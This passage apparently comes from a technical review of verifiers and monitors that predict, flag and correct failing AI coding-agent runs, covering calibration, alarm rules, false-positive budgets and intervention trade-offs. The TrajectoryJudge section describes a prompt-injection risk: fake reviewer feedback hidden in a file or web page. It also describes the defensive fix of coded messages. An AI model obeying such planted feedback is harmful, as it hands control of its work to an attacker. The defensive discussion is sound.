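| Fail-to-pass tests | 0.30, target 0.50 | 0.780 | 0.5 | 0.390 |
| Pass-to-pass tests | ignored | n/a | 0 | 0 |
| Ranking | −0.6 − 0.4 = −1.0 | 1.313 | 0.25 | 0.328 |
| Total | | | | 1.631 |

The first term penalises the verifier for giving a failed run a 60% chance of success. The penalty is much larger for confident mistakes, and would have been 3.0 for a prediction of 95%. The second term is lowest when the prediction equals the true fraction, but that minimum is still 0.693 when the true fraction is one half. The third term has no effect because its weight is zero.

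The ranking term comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. In the example, the penalty is large because the failed run has the higher score. If the two scores were swapped, the penalty would fall from 1.313 to 0.313.

The ranking loss depends only on the difference between the two runs' scores, so the verifier can't reduce it by lowering both scores when a task looks hard. Suppose it lowers both by 2. The loss on the failed run's result falls from 0.913 to 0.184, but the ranking loss stays at 1.313. The loss on the successful run's result rises, so this reduces the total loss only if most runs at the task fail.

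The ranking term has less influence than the final-result term. Here, the gradient pushing the failed run's score down is 0.60 from the final-result term and 0.25 × 0.73 = 0.18 from the ranking term. Wang and colleagues varied the input, the model size, the extra heads and the number of training runs, but did not test FailFast without the ranking term, so it is unclear how much that term contributes.

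### Platt scaling

*Platt scaling* improves a verifier's calibration with two numbers, *a* and *b*, fitted on runs with known results:

corrected probability = σ(*a* × *s* + *b*).

The slope *a* makes the scores more or less extreme, and *b* shifts them all in one direction. For example, suppose a developer trains a verifier on one success for every eight failures and uses it on an agent that succeeds 67% of the time, as in one of the SWE-RM experiments. If the scores are off only because the success rates differ, *a* = 1 and *b* is the difference in log-odds, ln(0.67/0.33) − ln(1/8), or about 2.8. The correction then raises a score of 0.30 to a probability of about 0.87.

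*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) compares Platt scaling with *temperature scaling*, which divides the raw score by a constant and has no *b*. Temperature scaling keeps a score of 0.5 fixed and never moves another score across it, so it can't make the correction in the example. The fitted slope for Platt scaling was positive in all 22 of the paper's model and task combinations. A positive slope preserves the order of the scores, so Platt scaling with such a slope changes neither the AUC nor the choice among finished attempts.

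In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of an overconfident verifier from 0.111 to 0.060 on 484 held-out answers to chemistry and materials questions, so the improvement may not be the same size on coding runs.

*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) prefers this method for software benchmarks because it has only two parameters and so needs little data. But the paper points out that a single correction assumes the same kind of error everywhere, and proposes separate corrections for clusters of similar cases. A coding verifier that is overconfident on one repository and underconfident on another could look well calibrated on average and still mislead the users of both.

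FailFast applies Platt scaling to the success head and then combines the result with two other numbers:

probability of failure = σ(*w*₁*v* + *w*₂*f̂* + *w*₃*φ* + *c*).

Here *v* is the calibrated success score, *f̂* is the predicted fraction of fail-to-pass tests, and *φ* is the fraction of the 100-step limit that the agent has used. Including *φ* lets FailFast treat the same prediction differently at different stages, since having no tests fixed is normal at step 10 but worrying at step 80. Wang and colleagues report that the combination consistently works better than the success score alone. They fitted the calibration on predictions from the evaluation runs, which could inflate the results, but performance was nearly identical when they fitted and tested it on separate tasks.

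### SWE-Critix: an analysis and then a verdict

Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-CRITIX*, trained a verifier that writes an analysis of the run and then answers YES or NO, so a developer can read reasons that a single number would not include. They started from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that already wrote out its reasoning. Their data came from CoderForge-Preview, an open collection of 258,000 runs by one policy model in the OpenHands scaffold. They discarded the 16% of runs that exceeded 64,000 tokens or had no submitted patch, so their results don't cover the longest runs.

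Hu and Chong trained the verifier in two stages, the first of which was supervised. For this stage, they took one successful and one failed run from each of several thousand issues. GPT-5.5 compared the two runs and wrote down what the agent did, what mistakes it made, and why each run succeeded or failed. Hu and Chong then adapted each analysis so that it made sense without the other run, and trained the verifier to reproduce the analyses and verdicts for 10,390 runs.

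The second stage used reinforcement learning on about 109,000 further runs that had test results but no written analyses. The verifier wrote eight responses for each run, and each response received a reward of

*r* = +1 if the verdict agreed with the tests, and −1 if it did not.

Responses with above-average rewards then became more likely. Hu and Chong tested all three versions on 43,445 runs from issues they had kept out of training. The last row of the table is a simple baseline.

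| Verifier | Accuracy | Recall on successful runs | Recall on failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 57% | 85% | 0.3% |
| After supervised training | 66% | 67% | 62% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78% | 85% | 64% |
| Always answering YES | 66% | 100% | 0% |

The base model had a strong bias towards labeling runs correct. It output NO only 68 times and identified 51 of the 14,704 failed runs. Of its responses, 9.6% did not follow the required format.

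Supervised training fixed the format and raised the number of failures caught to 9,181, but the verifier now wrongly rejected about a third of the successful runs. Two thirds of the test runs were successes, so always answering YES would have been slightly more accurate, which makes accuracy a poor measure here. The average of recall on successes and recall on failures is 50% for always answering YES, 65% after supervised training and 75% after reinforcement learning.

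Reinforcement learning mainly taught the verifier to accept successful runs. It added 5,404 correct verdicts, 5,159 on successful runs and 245 on failed ones. The final verifier still misses 36% of failures, and its NO verdicts are right 69% of the time. Hu and Chong suggest that failures are more varied than successes and that the signs of failure can be subtle.

Accuracy also depended on the source of the tasks. On runs from SWE-smith, which make up more than half of the test set, final accuracy was 82%. On runs from R2E-Gym it was 62%, below the 68% from always answering YES. Hu and Chong split the data by issue, not by repository, so the verifier had probably trained on other issues from many of the same projects. It might do worse on an unfamiliar codebase.

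The reward also limits how a developer can use the verdict. Suppose the verifier estimates the chance of success at *q*. Answering YES earns *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 on average, and answering NO earns 1 − 2*q*. YES earns more whenever *q* is above one half, so training doesn't reward the verifier for distinguishing a 0.51 chance from a 0.99 chance. With only a YES or NO, the developer has no threshold to adjust. Asking for several verdicts and counting the YES answers might provide a threshold, but Hu and Chong collected only one verdict per run.

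They also leave evaluation of the written analyses to future work. GPT-5.5 wrote its analyses with a successful and a failed run side by side, but the trained verifier has only one run to explain. The verifier could reach the right verdict but give the wrong reason, which would matter to a developer using the explanation to correct the agent.

A verifier can also generate several judgements at once. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the outcome, assess progress, evaluate the run against rubrics and score individual actions.

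### Dockerless: looking up evidence in the repository

All of these verifiers rely on what the log contains. If the agent on the duration bug had never searched for the pattern, the log would have contained no sign of the second copy. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the verifier explore the repository. It judges the final patch rather than the whole run, and it doesn't execute the patch. It works in three stages.

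1. The verifier reads the issue and a *reference patch*, which is a known correct fix. It writes two to four questions about where the fix belongs, how the code should behave, what tests would show, or what else might break.
2. A separate sub-agent investigates each question with read-only commands such as text searches, and returns an answer with file names and line numbers.
3. The verifier reads the answers, the reference patch and the candidate patch, and outputs 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The relative probability of the two tokens gives the score, as in SWE-RM.

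For the duration bug, one question might be whether any other code parses durations. A text search would find the command-line tool, and the verifier could then detect that the candidate patch doesn't change it. In the published prompts, the sub-agents receive the reference patch but not the candidate patch. They gather evidence about what a correct fix needs, and only the final stage compares the candidate patch with that evidence.

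Zeng and colleagues trained Dockerless, a 9-billion-parameter verifier, on examples from 3,700 issues. A larger model, GLM-5, produced the questions, answers and verdicts, and they kept only the examples whose verdict matched the test results. On 500 balanced samples from SWE-bench Verified, Dockerless reached an AUC of 0.810, compared with 0.667 for the best of four earlier trained verifiers and 0.759 for GPT-5.4 prompted as a judge.

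Exploration accounts for only a small part of this lead. With no questions, Dockerless still had an AUC of 0.783, so the questions and answers added 0.027. Six or eight questions gave slightly lower results than four. With 500 samples, an AUC near 0.81 has a standard error of about 0.02, so the benefit of exploring is plausible but not established. Much of the rest of the lead may come from the reference patch, which the earlier trained verifiers were not designed to use. GPT-5.4 did receive the patch, so the gap of 0.051 between Dockerless and GPT-5.4 is the fairer comparison.

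In one example, Dockerless judged a fix better than the best earlier verifier did. An agent had fixed a colour bug in the plotting library matplotlib with a short inline condition, while the reference patch introduced a helper variable. The agent's fix passed the tests. The earlier verifier scored it 0.035, and Dockerless scored it 0.996 after checking that the change covered both axes.

Dockerless needs a reference patch, so it can't judge a fix for an unsolved issue. It suits training, where many projects have a recorded fix but no working test environment. Zeng and colleagues used it to reward a 9-billion-parameter policy model during reinforcement learning, and the trained model solved 62.0% of SWE-bench Verified. The same model solved 62.4% when trained with rewards from executed tests, and 60.6% with rewards from the best earlier verifier.

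*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) replaces the score with a certificate. Its agents divide the judgement into explicit claims, run checks on them and attach the evidence. The rules for combining the claims are strict, so missing evidence counts against approval. The system can also decline to give a verdict.

### Size and speed

A larger verifier is not always better. Wang and colleagues trained FailFast with 0.6 billion and with 4 billion parameters and compared the share of failing runs each caught:

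| Limit on false alarms | Qwen3.5-9B, 0.6B verifier | Qwen3.5-9B, 4B verifier | Qwen3.6-27B, 0.6B verifier | Qwen3.6-27B, 4B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39.8% | 37.8% | 30.5% | 25.7% |
| 15% | 62.2% | 57.9% | 58.1% | 47.3% |
| 25% | 69.1% | 69.5% | 68.3% | 58.7% |

FailFast concludes that a small model is enough to detect signs of failure in a prefix. Its small model needs about 2 gigabytes of graphics memory and adds an estimated 0.1% to 0.6% to the computation. That conclusion may be true for an input of 4,096 tokens and training data from 350 tasks. A larger model might benefit more from the full log or more varied data, so the result doesn't settle which size is best for other verifiers.

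SWE-RM has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token, which reduces computation, although all 30 billion must still be held in memory. Shum and colleagues say it responds about as quickly to long inputs as to short ones, because it outputs one token and can process the input in parallel. A longer input still requires more computation, so the response time can stay the same only while the hardware has spare capacity.

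Wang and colleagues timed the OpenHands critic and o3, the large model that had annotated its training data, on ten real segments. The critic took 1.1 seconds on average to predict all the rubric features, and o3 took 17.0 seconds. The comparison is rough because the critic ran on their own server and they reached o3 through an online service. But o3 also has to write out its reasoning and annotations, which takes time on any hardware, and the same is true of SWE-Critix.

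Dockerless is much slower. During reinforcement learning, Zeng and colleagues scored each patch twice and averaged the scores, which took about 180 seconds per run. The runs took 2,308 seconds on average, so scoring added little to the total time. Scoring this way after every step of a fifty-step run would take two and a half hours.

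## When a score becomes an alarm

A verifier that scores a run after every step produces dozens of scores, and some will be low by chance even when the run is going well. A developer therefore needs a rule for deciding from the whole sequence of scores whether to stop the run.

### FailFast's alarm rule

In FailFast, Wang and colleagues use this rule:

1. For the first 20 steps, do nothing. The verifier doesn't even run.
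2. After each later step, compute the probability of failure, which combines the success score, the predicted test progress and the share of the step limit used.
3. If this probability reaches a threshold, count one vote to stop.
4. Stop the run when the votes reach *M* in total, or *K* in a row.

Suppose the threshold is 0.70 and a run gets these scores:

| Step | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 |
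|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Votes in total | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Votes in a row | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A rule that stops the run after five votes in total does so at step 26, while a rule that requires three votes in a row can't stop it before step 27. Counting total votes catches runs that look bad most of the time. Requiring votes in a row avoids stopping runs in which the agent recovers from a bad patch.

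The 20-step wait avoids alarms based on the noisy start of a run, but FailFast can't stop a run that ends sooner. The five-step run on the duration bug would end long before the first check.

Wang and colleagues search over thresholds from 0.30 to 0.96, *M* from 1 to 12, *K* from 1 to 8, and a first check between step 20 and step 50. They keep the combination that catches the most failing runs while staying within the *false-positive budget*, the share of successful runs that the developer is willing to stop by mistake.

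### AgentStop's signals

FailFast reads the text of the run, while *AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) uses by-products of the policy model's computation. AgentStop was designed to save energy on laptops, where a large verifier could use more power than it saves. In the paper's measurements, a failed coding run used about 3% of a large laptop battery.

AgentStop uses three kinds of signal from each step:

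- the ten lowest probabilities that the policy model gave to tokens it wrote;
- the number of tokens it wrote;
- how much of the previous step it repeated.

A low token probability means the model was unsure what to write. Most tokens in a command are nearly certain, so an average would hide the few doubtful ones. The repetition signal helps detect loops. A set of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, turns these signals into a prediction. AgentStop makes this prediction only once, at a fixed step within the first ten.

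Pham and colleagues tested AgentStop on SWE-bench Verified with a compressed 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which solved only 94 of the 500 tasks. The AUC was between 0.6 and 0.7 in the first ten steps. With the check at step 5, AgentStop cut wasted energy by 18–19% and lost less than 5% of the successes, which is fewer than five tasks. Wasted energy here includes the energy used by runs that would have succeeded if AgentStop hadn't stopped them. A policy model that fails four times out of five is an easy case for such a tool, because few of the tool's alarms can be wrong.

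Most closed models don't return token probabilities through their APIs, especially when the model reasons before it answers, so AgentStop can't monitor them. Methods that read the policy model's hidden states don't work on closed models either, because those states aren't exposed. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple linear classifiers on hidden states from small open models in a crafting game and a simulated shop. These classifiers predicted failure from the first round, when one using visible behaviour and token probabilities was barely better than chance. A developer using a closed model can't get that early signal and has to rely on the text.

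### FailFast compared with AgentStop and a step count

Wang and colleagues collected 11 runs of each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They used 350 tasks for training, 50 for validation and 100 for testing, and kept all runs of a task in the same group. The results below come from five runs of each test task, or 500 runs per policy model. They trained FailFast only on runs by Qwen3.6-27B, then applied it to three other policy models without retraining.

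Retraining AgentStop on the same runs and applying it after every step improved its recall. The table also includes the control that only counts steps. Each cell gives recall, precision and the share of all tokens saved, in percent.

| Policy model and budget | FailFast | AgentStop | Step count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, 5% | 34.7 / 88.2 / 15.7 | 35.1 / 89.2 / 10.2 | 34.7 / 88.2 / 10.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 25% | 72.2 / 75.7 / 50.1 | 62.9 / 73.1 / 43.8 | 57.1 / 71.2 / 38.3 |
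| Qwen3.6-27B, 5% | 30.5 / 76.1 / 20.4 | 21.0 / 68.6 / 12.5 | 19.8 / 67.3 / 11.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 25% | 68.3 / 58.8 / 49.0 | 54.5 / 52.3 / 37.2 | 50.9 / 51.8 / 33.7 |
| Gemma4-31B, 5% | 27.2 / 82.1 / 14.6 | 23.8 / 78.7 / 10.3 | 20.8 / 75.0 / 10.0 |
| Gemma4-31B, 25% | 57.4 / 61.1 / 32.3 | 51.5 / 61.9 / 27.5 | 51.5 / 61.9 / 27.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 5% | 22.7 / 69.8 / 16.0 | n/a | 17.8 / 64.4 / 12.0 |
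| Gemini 3 Flash, 25% | 44.8 / 46.8 / 37.1 | n/a | 32.5 / 40.8 / 30.2 |

FailFast saved the most tokens in every row. Across three open models, five budgets and two rivals, its recall of failing runs was significantly higher in 25 of 30 comparisons and never significantly lower. The significance tests treat the 500 runs as independent, but they come from only 100 tasks, so this evidence is somewhat weaker than it appears.

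AgentStop did only a little better than the step count. On Gemma4-31B at the 25% budget their results are identical, so AgentStop's other signals apparently added nothing there. Token probabilities may still be useful, because the original AgentStop works in the first ten steps, when a step count provides little information.

Liang and colleagues also tested a step count against their monitor, StopLoss. The step count's AUC was between 0.47 and 0.53, compared with 0.56 to 0.62 for StopLoss. But they compared runs at points of similar spending, which removes most of the information in a step count. FailFast's control is the harder test because its step count still reflects that failing runs last longer.

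A detector can have high recall and still be of little use if its alarms come late. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared monitoring methods on three benchmarks of agents that use tools and command lines. With thresholds set for a 10% false-positive rate, two older methods caught 81% to 100% of failing runs on average, but raised the alarm just before those runs ended. PrefixGuard's alarms came earlier, though it didn't always catch more failures.

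FailFast saved many more tokens per stopped run. On Qwen3.6-27B at the 5% budget, it stopped 13.4% of the runs and saved 20.4% of the tokens. Stopping a run therefore saved, on average, about one and a half times as many tokens as an average complete run uses.

### Transfer to other policy models

Gemini 3 Flash is the only closed model in the experiment, and AgentStop couldn't monitor it. FailFast could, and at the 5% budget it saved about as many tokens as on the open models. But its recall was lower. At the 25% budget, 83 of the 156 runs it stopped would have succeeded, so more than half of the alarms were wrong.

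Transferred verifiers also saved fewer tokens on the open models than verifiers trained on each model's own runs. For Qwen3.5-9B at the 5% budget, the verifier trained on its own runs saved 27.4% of tokens, compared with 15.7% for the transferred one. For Gemma4-31B at the 25% budget, the savings were 54.2% and 32.3%. A developer who has logs from the policy model in use should probably train the verifier on them.

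Even the transferred verifier needs some labelled runs from each new policy model to set its threshold. Wang and colleagues set both the thresholds and the calibration on the evaluation runs, so the false-positive rates match the budgets by construction. Their check on separate tasks used the same benchmark.

### What the rates mean for 100 runs

Without FailFast, Qwen3.6-27B solved the task in 66.6% of its runs. The rates in the table then imply the following for 100 runs:

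| | 5% budget | 25% budget |
|---|---|---|
| Runs stopped | 13.4 | 38.8 |
| of which would have failed | 10.2 | 22.8 |
| of which would have succeeded | 3.2 | 16.0 |
| Successes left | 63.4 | 50.6 |
| Tokens saved | 20.4% | 49.0% |

Stopping 13.4 runs at random would have ended about nine that were going to succeed, so the alarm is much better than chance. But at the 25% budget, the developer halves the bill and loses about a quarter of the solved tasks, unless something like RestartSmart, the second half of Wang and colleagues' system, retries the stopped runs. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the alarm mainly detects hard tasks. If so, the trade-off looks worse, because the developer could have skipped those tasks before spending anything.

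The extra alarms at the looser budget are also less reliable. Moving from 5% to 25% stops another 25.4 runs, of which 12.6 would have failed and 12.8 would have succeeded. About half of these extra alarms are correct, although the average precision at the 25% budget is still 58.8%. Someone deciding whether to loosen the budget should look at the precision of the extra alarms.

### EET: comparing the work with a past fix

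A controller can also save money by stopping a run whose work is already done. *EET* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) does this using past fixes.

1. After an agent solves an issue, its language model writes a short record of the problem, the main steps and the reasons to trust the fix. EET discards failed attempts.
2. When a new issue arrives, a text search finds the most similar record and adds it to the agent's instructions. If nothing is similar enough, the agent works without one.
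3. Each time the agent edits code or runs a test, the model rates its confidence in the current patch from 0 to 100. Above 90, the agent stops and submits.
4. If the agent normally writes several patches, the model also rates each finished one. Above 90, no more are necessary. Below 40, the agent gives up on finding a better one. In between, it writes another.

For the duration bug, a useful record might describe an earlier fix that had to change two copies of the same pattern. Comparing the new patch with that fix could show the model that a second copy may also need changing.

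Guo and colleagues built the records from 207 older tasks and tested EET on SWE-bench Verified with three agents and two language models. EET cut total cost by 19% to 55%. The share of tasks solved fell by at most 0.2 percentage points, and it rose by more than 7 points for Agentless, the weakest of the three agents. Part of that gain probably comes from the advice in the records, so the results don't show the effect of stopping alone.

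An experiment with Trae Agent, the most expensive of the three, separates the effect of the records from that of early stopping. The full method cost 28.2% less than the plain agent and solved the same number of tasks. With the records alone, the agent cost 3.1% more than the plain one, so the saving came from early stopping. Early stopping without the records cut the cost by 58.9% but lowered the share of tasks solved by 10.4 points. The model evidently stopped too readily when it had no past fix to compare with.

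The confidence ratings help predict whether a patch will pass the tests. Patches rated above 90 passed 64% to 93% of the time, depending on the agent and model, and patches rated below 40 passed 9% to 14% of the time. But a high rating can still be unreliable, since more than a third of the patches that one agent rated above 90 failed.

EET also did better than a tight limit on the number of steps. Guo and colleagues set the limit at the 25th percentile of past runs and extended it once, to the median, if the agent needed more time. This cut the cost by 41.4% on average but lowered the share of tasks solved by 10.7 percentage points.

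EET and FailFast suit different situations. EET needs a set of solved issues and a patch or test result to judge, and much of its benefit comes from recognising success. It doesn't check for an agent that has spent thirty steps reading the wrong files without editing anything. A verifier of unfinished runs could help in that case.

### Why repeated checks produce more false alarms

A false-positive budget applies to the whole run, but a monitor may check the run many times. If each check wrongly flags 2% of successful runs and the errors are independent, a monitor that checks 20 times will stop 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33% of successful runs.

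In practice the errors overlap, because a run that looks bad at one step often looks bad at the next. Ruan and colleagues give an example with two checks that each pass 98% of successful runs. If both checks flag the same successful runs, 98% pass both, but if they flag entirely different ones, only 96% do. The error rate for the whole run therefore depends on this overlap as well as on the error rate of each check.

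Calibration doesn't solve this either. If a well-calibrated monitor stops runs with a 5% chance of success, 5% of the stopped runs would have succeeded, but the share of all successful runs that it stops could be higher or lower than 5%.

The simplest remedy is to set the threshold using each run's worst score, because a monitor that stops at the first score past the threshold will stop a run if and only if its worst score is past it. Liang and colleagues recorded the worst score in each of 90 successful runs and set StopLoss's threshold so that at most 5% of the runs, or four, would cross it.

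### E-valuator's sequential test

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, add a second idea, which is to use the whole history of scores and not only the latest one. After step *t*, let *g* be the estimated chance of success given all the scores so far, and let π be the agent's overall success rate. E-valuator computes

*M*ₜ = ((1 − *g*) / *g*) × (π / (1 − π)).

The likelihood ratio is how likely the score history is in a failing run divided by how likely it is in a successful one. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time and the scores so far suggest a 20% chance of success, the ratio is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 6, so such a history is six times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one.

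If the ratio were exact, its average over successful runs would never exceed 1, however many checks the monitor made. The chance that it ever reached 20 in a successful run would then be at most 1/20, or 5%, by a result that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. The developer could therefore stop a run when its ratio reached 20.

The ratio is only an estimate, however, so E-valuator sets the threshold from data:

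1. Collect runs with known results and divide them into two groups.
2. Use the first group to learn how score histories relate to success.
3. In the second group, take the successful runs and record the highest ratio that each one reaches.
4. Choose a threshold high enough that, with a stated confidence, no more than the budgeted share of future successful runs will cross it.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on mathematics and question answering, in one experiment with a loose limit that let it stop up to 40% of successful runs. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, stopping whenever the raw score fell below 0.4 ended 60% of the successful runs. E-valuator ended 31% of them and caught 78% of the failures. A threshold on the latest score alone, set to stay within the limit, caught only 36% of the failures, so using the score history made a large difference.

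E-valuator's savings were more modest. On a set of mathematics problems, it used 84% of the tokens but lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%, losing about one success in seven to save about one token in six. The experiments included no coding runs, so it is unclear how much the method would improve on FailFast's vote counting. It is essential to set the false-positive rate for the whole run, as both methods do.

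### When the budget doesn't hold

E-valuator's guarantee depends on future runs resembling the runs used to set the threshold. StopLoss shows what can happen when they don't. It checks a run every three steps, starting at step 5, and stops it after one bad score. For GPT-5.6 Luna, Liang and colleagues set the threshold on tasks from SWE-rebench. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they set it on early runs from the two test benchmarks and excluded those tasks from the evaluation. They aimed for a 5% false-positive rate in both cases.

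| Policy model and benchmark | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, SWE-bench Verified | 3 of 306 (1.0%) | 6 of 119 (5.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, SWE-bench Verified | 0 of 326 (0%) | 0 of 99 (0%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, SWE-bench Pro | 40 of 144 (27.8%) | 30 of 69 (43.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, SWE-bench Pro | 9 of 107 (8.4%) | 21 of 106 (19.8%) |

StopLoss stopped more good runs than bad ones with GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Pro, and it never raised an alarm with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified. The problem could not be detected from the AUC, which for GPT-5.6 Luna was similar on Verified (0.622) and Pro (0.614).

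Liang and colleagues offer two explanations for the increase. Successful runs by GPT-5.6 Luna are longer on Pro, with a median of 16 steps compared with 13, which gives the monitor more chances to make a mistake. The scores of successful runs may also differ between the benchmarks. Longer runs can't account for much of the increase, because three extra steps allow only one extra check at the median, so most of it probably comes from the difference in scores.

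A developer can measure the real false-alarm rate by letting the monitor record its alarms on live work without acting on them. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor would stop no more than 5% of successful runs, the developer needs at least 59 successful runs, even if the monitor flags none of them, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Ruan and colleagues calculate that a 2% limit takes 149 successful runs and a 1% limit takes 299. E-valuator's stricter settings require 116 for a 5% limit. With fewer, its threshold becomes infinite and it never stops a run.

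## What to do after an alarm: correct, restart or change model

After an alarm, a developer can let the agent continue with advice, restart the task, or give the task to another model.

### Advice during the run

SWE-PRM (Gandhi, Tsay and colleagues, 2025) corrects an agent while it works. "PRM" stands for process reward model, a model that judges the steps of a run and not only its result. In SWE-PRM, a strong general model reads the run in progress and checks it for errors from a fixed list of common inefficiencies. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples from the list: redundant exploration, loops of tool calls, and failure to stop. The general model writes feedback, which goes into the policy model's prompt, and the agent continues with its history intact. If an agent had opened the durations file four times without changing it, the feedback might tell it to stop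 reading and make the edit.

Developers can now get this kind of periodic review as a ready-made component. Pydantic's *Trajectory Judge* documents TrajectoryJudge, part of a Python toolkit for building agents. With its default settings, it works like this:

1. After every 10 requests to the policy model, the software sends a second model the latest 20,000 tokens of the run. If the run is longer than that, the excerpt also keeps the user's original request, shortened to half the window if necessary.
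2. The second model returns one of two verdicts, AllGood or Steer. Steer comes with a short message.
3. After AllGood, nothing happens. After Steer, the message enters the conversation at the policy model's next request and stays there.
4. Later reviews include the earlier messages, so the reviewer can check whether the agent followed them.

The agent normally keeps working during a review, so a slow reviewer's advice may arrive several steps late. If a review is still running when the next is due, the software skips the next one. Over 100 requests, the reviewer reads at most 200,000 tokens. The policy model would read about 10 million if each step added 2,000 tokens, so the reviewer adds little to the total.

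The reviewer also creates a security problem, because an agent that follows its messages might also follow a fake one hidden in a file or web page. TrajectoryJudge therefore gives each message a random code, and a system note tells the policy model to ignore feedback without a matching code. Pydantic recommends trying reminders based on fixed rules first, since they need no second model. Its documentation gives no figures on how often the reviewer's advice helps.

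Nanda and colleagues tested a similar system, Wink, on coding agents at Meta. Wink looks for departures from the user's instructions, loops, and repeated tool errors, which together affected 29% of about 43,000 logged sessions. In a 15-day test on live traffic, half of which ran with Wink, the system reduced token use per session by 5.3% and the number of times engineers had to step in by 4.2%. The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%.

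Agents reportedly recovered in 91% of the runs that received one intervention from Wink. This figure probably overstates Wink's effect, because a language model judged recovery from the next 15 steps and some agents had already corrected themselves before the advice arrived. A separate experiment with a control group gives a better estimate. When Wink only watched, 18.6% of its checks found a problem, compared with 15.1% when it also gave advice, a reduction of just under a fifth. In a sample of runs that did not recover, the most common reason was that the agent ignored the advice. None of these measures shows whether the final code was correct.

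### Recoveries and disruptions

Fewer loops don't necessarily mean more solved tasks, because advice can also distract an agent that was doing well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, describe this tradeoff with three numbers:

- *p*, the share of tasks that the agent fails without intervention;
- *r*, the *recovery rate*, the share of those failures that become successes with intervention;
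- *d*, the *disruption rate*, the share of successes that become failures with intervention.

The change in the success rate is then

*p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*,

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). An agent that fails less often than this break-even rate is better left alone.

The formula helps explain the results Wang and colleagues got when they reproduced SWE-PRM to compare it with their own system. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the feedback, at $0.12 to $0.15 per task. For each policy model, they compared 500 runs with and without the feedback. The rates below are calculated from their counts of runs fixed and broken.

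| | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved without feedback | 48.2% | 66.6% | 62.2% |
| Solved with feedback | 52.4% | 63.4% | 63.0% |
| Failing runs fixed | 63 of 259 | 24 of 167 | 40 of 189 |
| Successful runs broken | 42 of 241 | 40 of 333 | 36 of 311 |
| Recovery rate | 24% | 14% | 21% |
| Disruption rate | 17% | 12% | 12% |
| Break-even failure rate | 42% | 46% | 35% |
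| Actual failure rate | 52% | 33% | 38% |

The feedback raised the 9B model's score by 4.2 points and lowered the 27B model's by 3.2 points. Both changes fall just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. Wang and colleagues suggest that advice from a much stronger model helps a weak agent but interrupts the coherent reasoning of a capable one. The counts only partly support this. The feedback turned a smaller share of the 27B model's successes into failures than it did for the 9B model. The 27B model did worse overall because the feedback rescued fewer of its failures and because it started with twice as many successes as failures. At the same rates, an agent that solves 97% of its tasks would lose about 11 points.

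Some of these changes would have happened without any feedback, since a second run of the same task can end differently. A developer can estimate how many by running the agent twice with no intervention and counting the results that change.

### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Vasudev and colleagues tested whether accurate predictions are enough to make intervention worthwhile. They trained a critic of 0.6 billion parameters that reached an AUC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. When the critic's predicted probability of failure exceeded 0.6, the software either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a short warning. The software could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 steps.

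On the HotpotQA questions, none of the four versions improved any of the three agents. With the best version for each agent, GLM-4.7 stayed at 70.3%, Qwen-3-8B fell from 57.0% to 54.7%, and MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64.0% to 38.5%. With MiniMax, one intervention often led to another until no steps were left, and the share of its runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

Better predictions would not have helped much. Qwen-3-8B solved 51% of the questions when the critic decided when to intervene and 49% when the software intervened at random at the same rate. If the software had intervened only in runs that were going to fail, Qwen-3-8B would have solved 64.7%, a gain of 7.7 points. Always picking the better of two attempts would have given 68.0%, but that requires a second full run and perfect judgement.

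In every disruption analysed, the agent would have answered correctly in its first step or two. For example, one question asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners. The agent knew the answer, "gweilo", but after three interventions it gave Chinese characters instead of the English spelling, which counted as wrong. Coding agents rarely finish a repository task in two steps, and FailFast waits 20 steps before its first check. The HotpotQA results therefore probably overstate the danger for coding agents, but they show that a high AUC doesn't make an intervention safe.

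Intervention did help on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that the agents usually failed. In a pilot on 50 tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, with a recovery rate of 12% and a disruption rate of 56%. The break-even failure rate was therefore 82%, and the formula gives an expected gain of

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045,

or 4.5 points. In the full test on 202 tasks, warnings raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before anyone turns on an intervention. A pilot this small estimates one of the rates poorly, however. If an agent fails 89% of 50 tasks, it succeeds at only five or six, which is too few for a reliable disruption rate unless the developer repeats the runs.

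### RestartSmart: a new run with the old edits on offer

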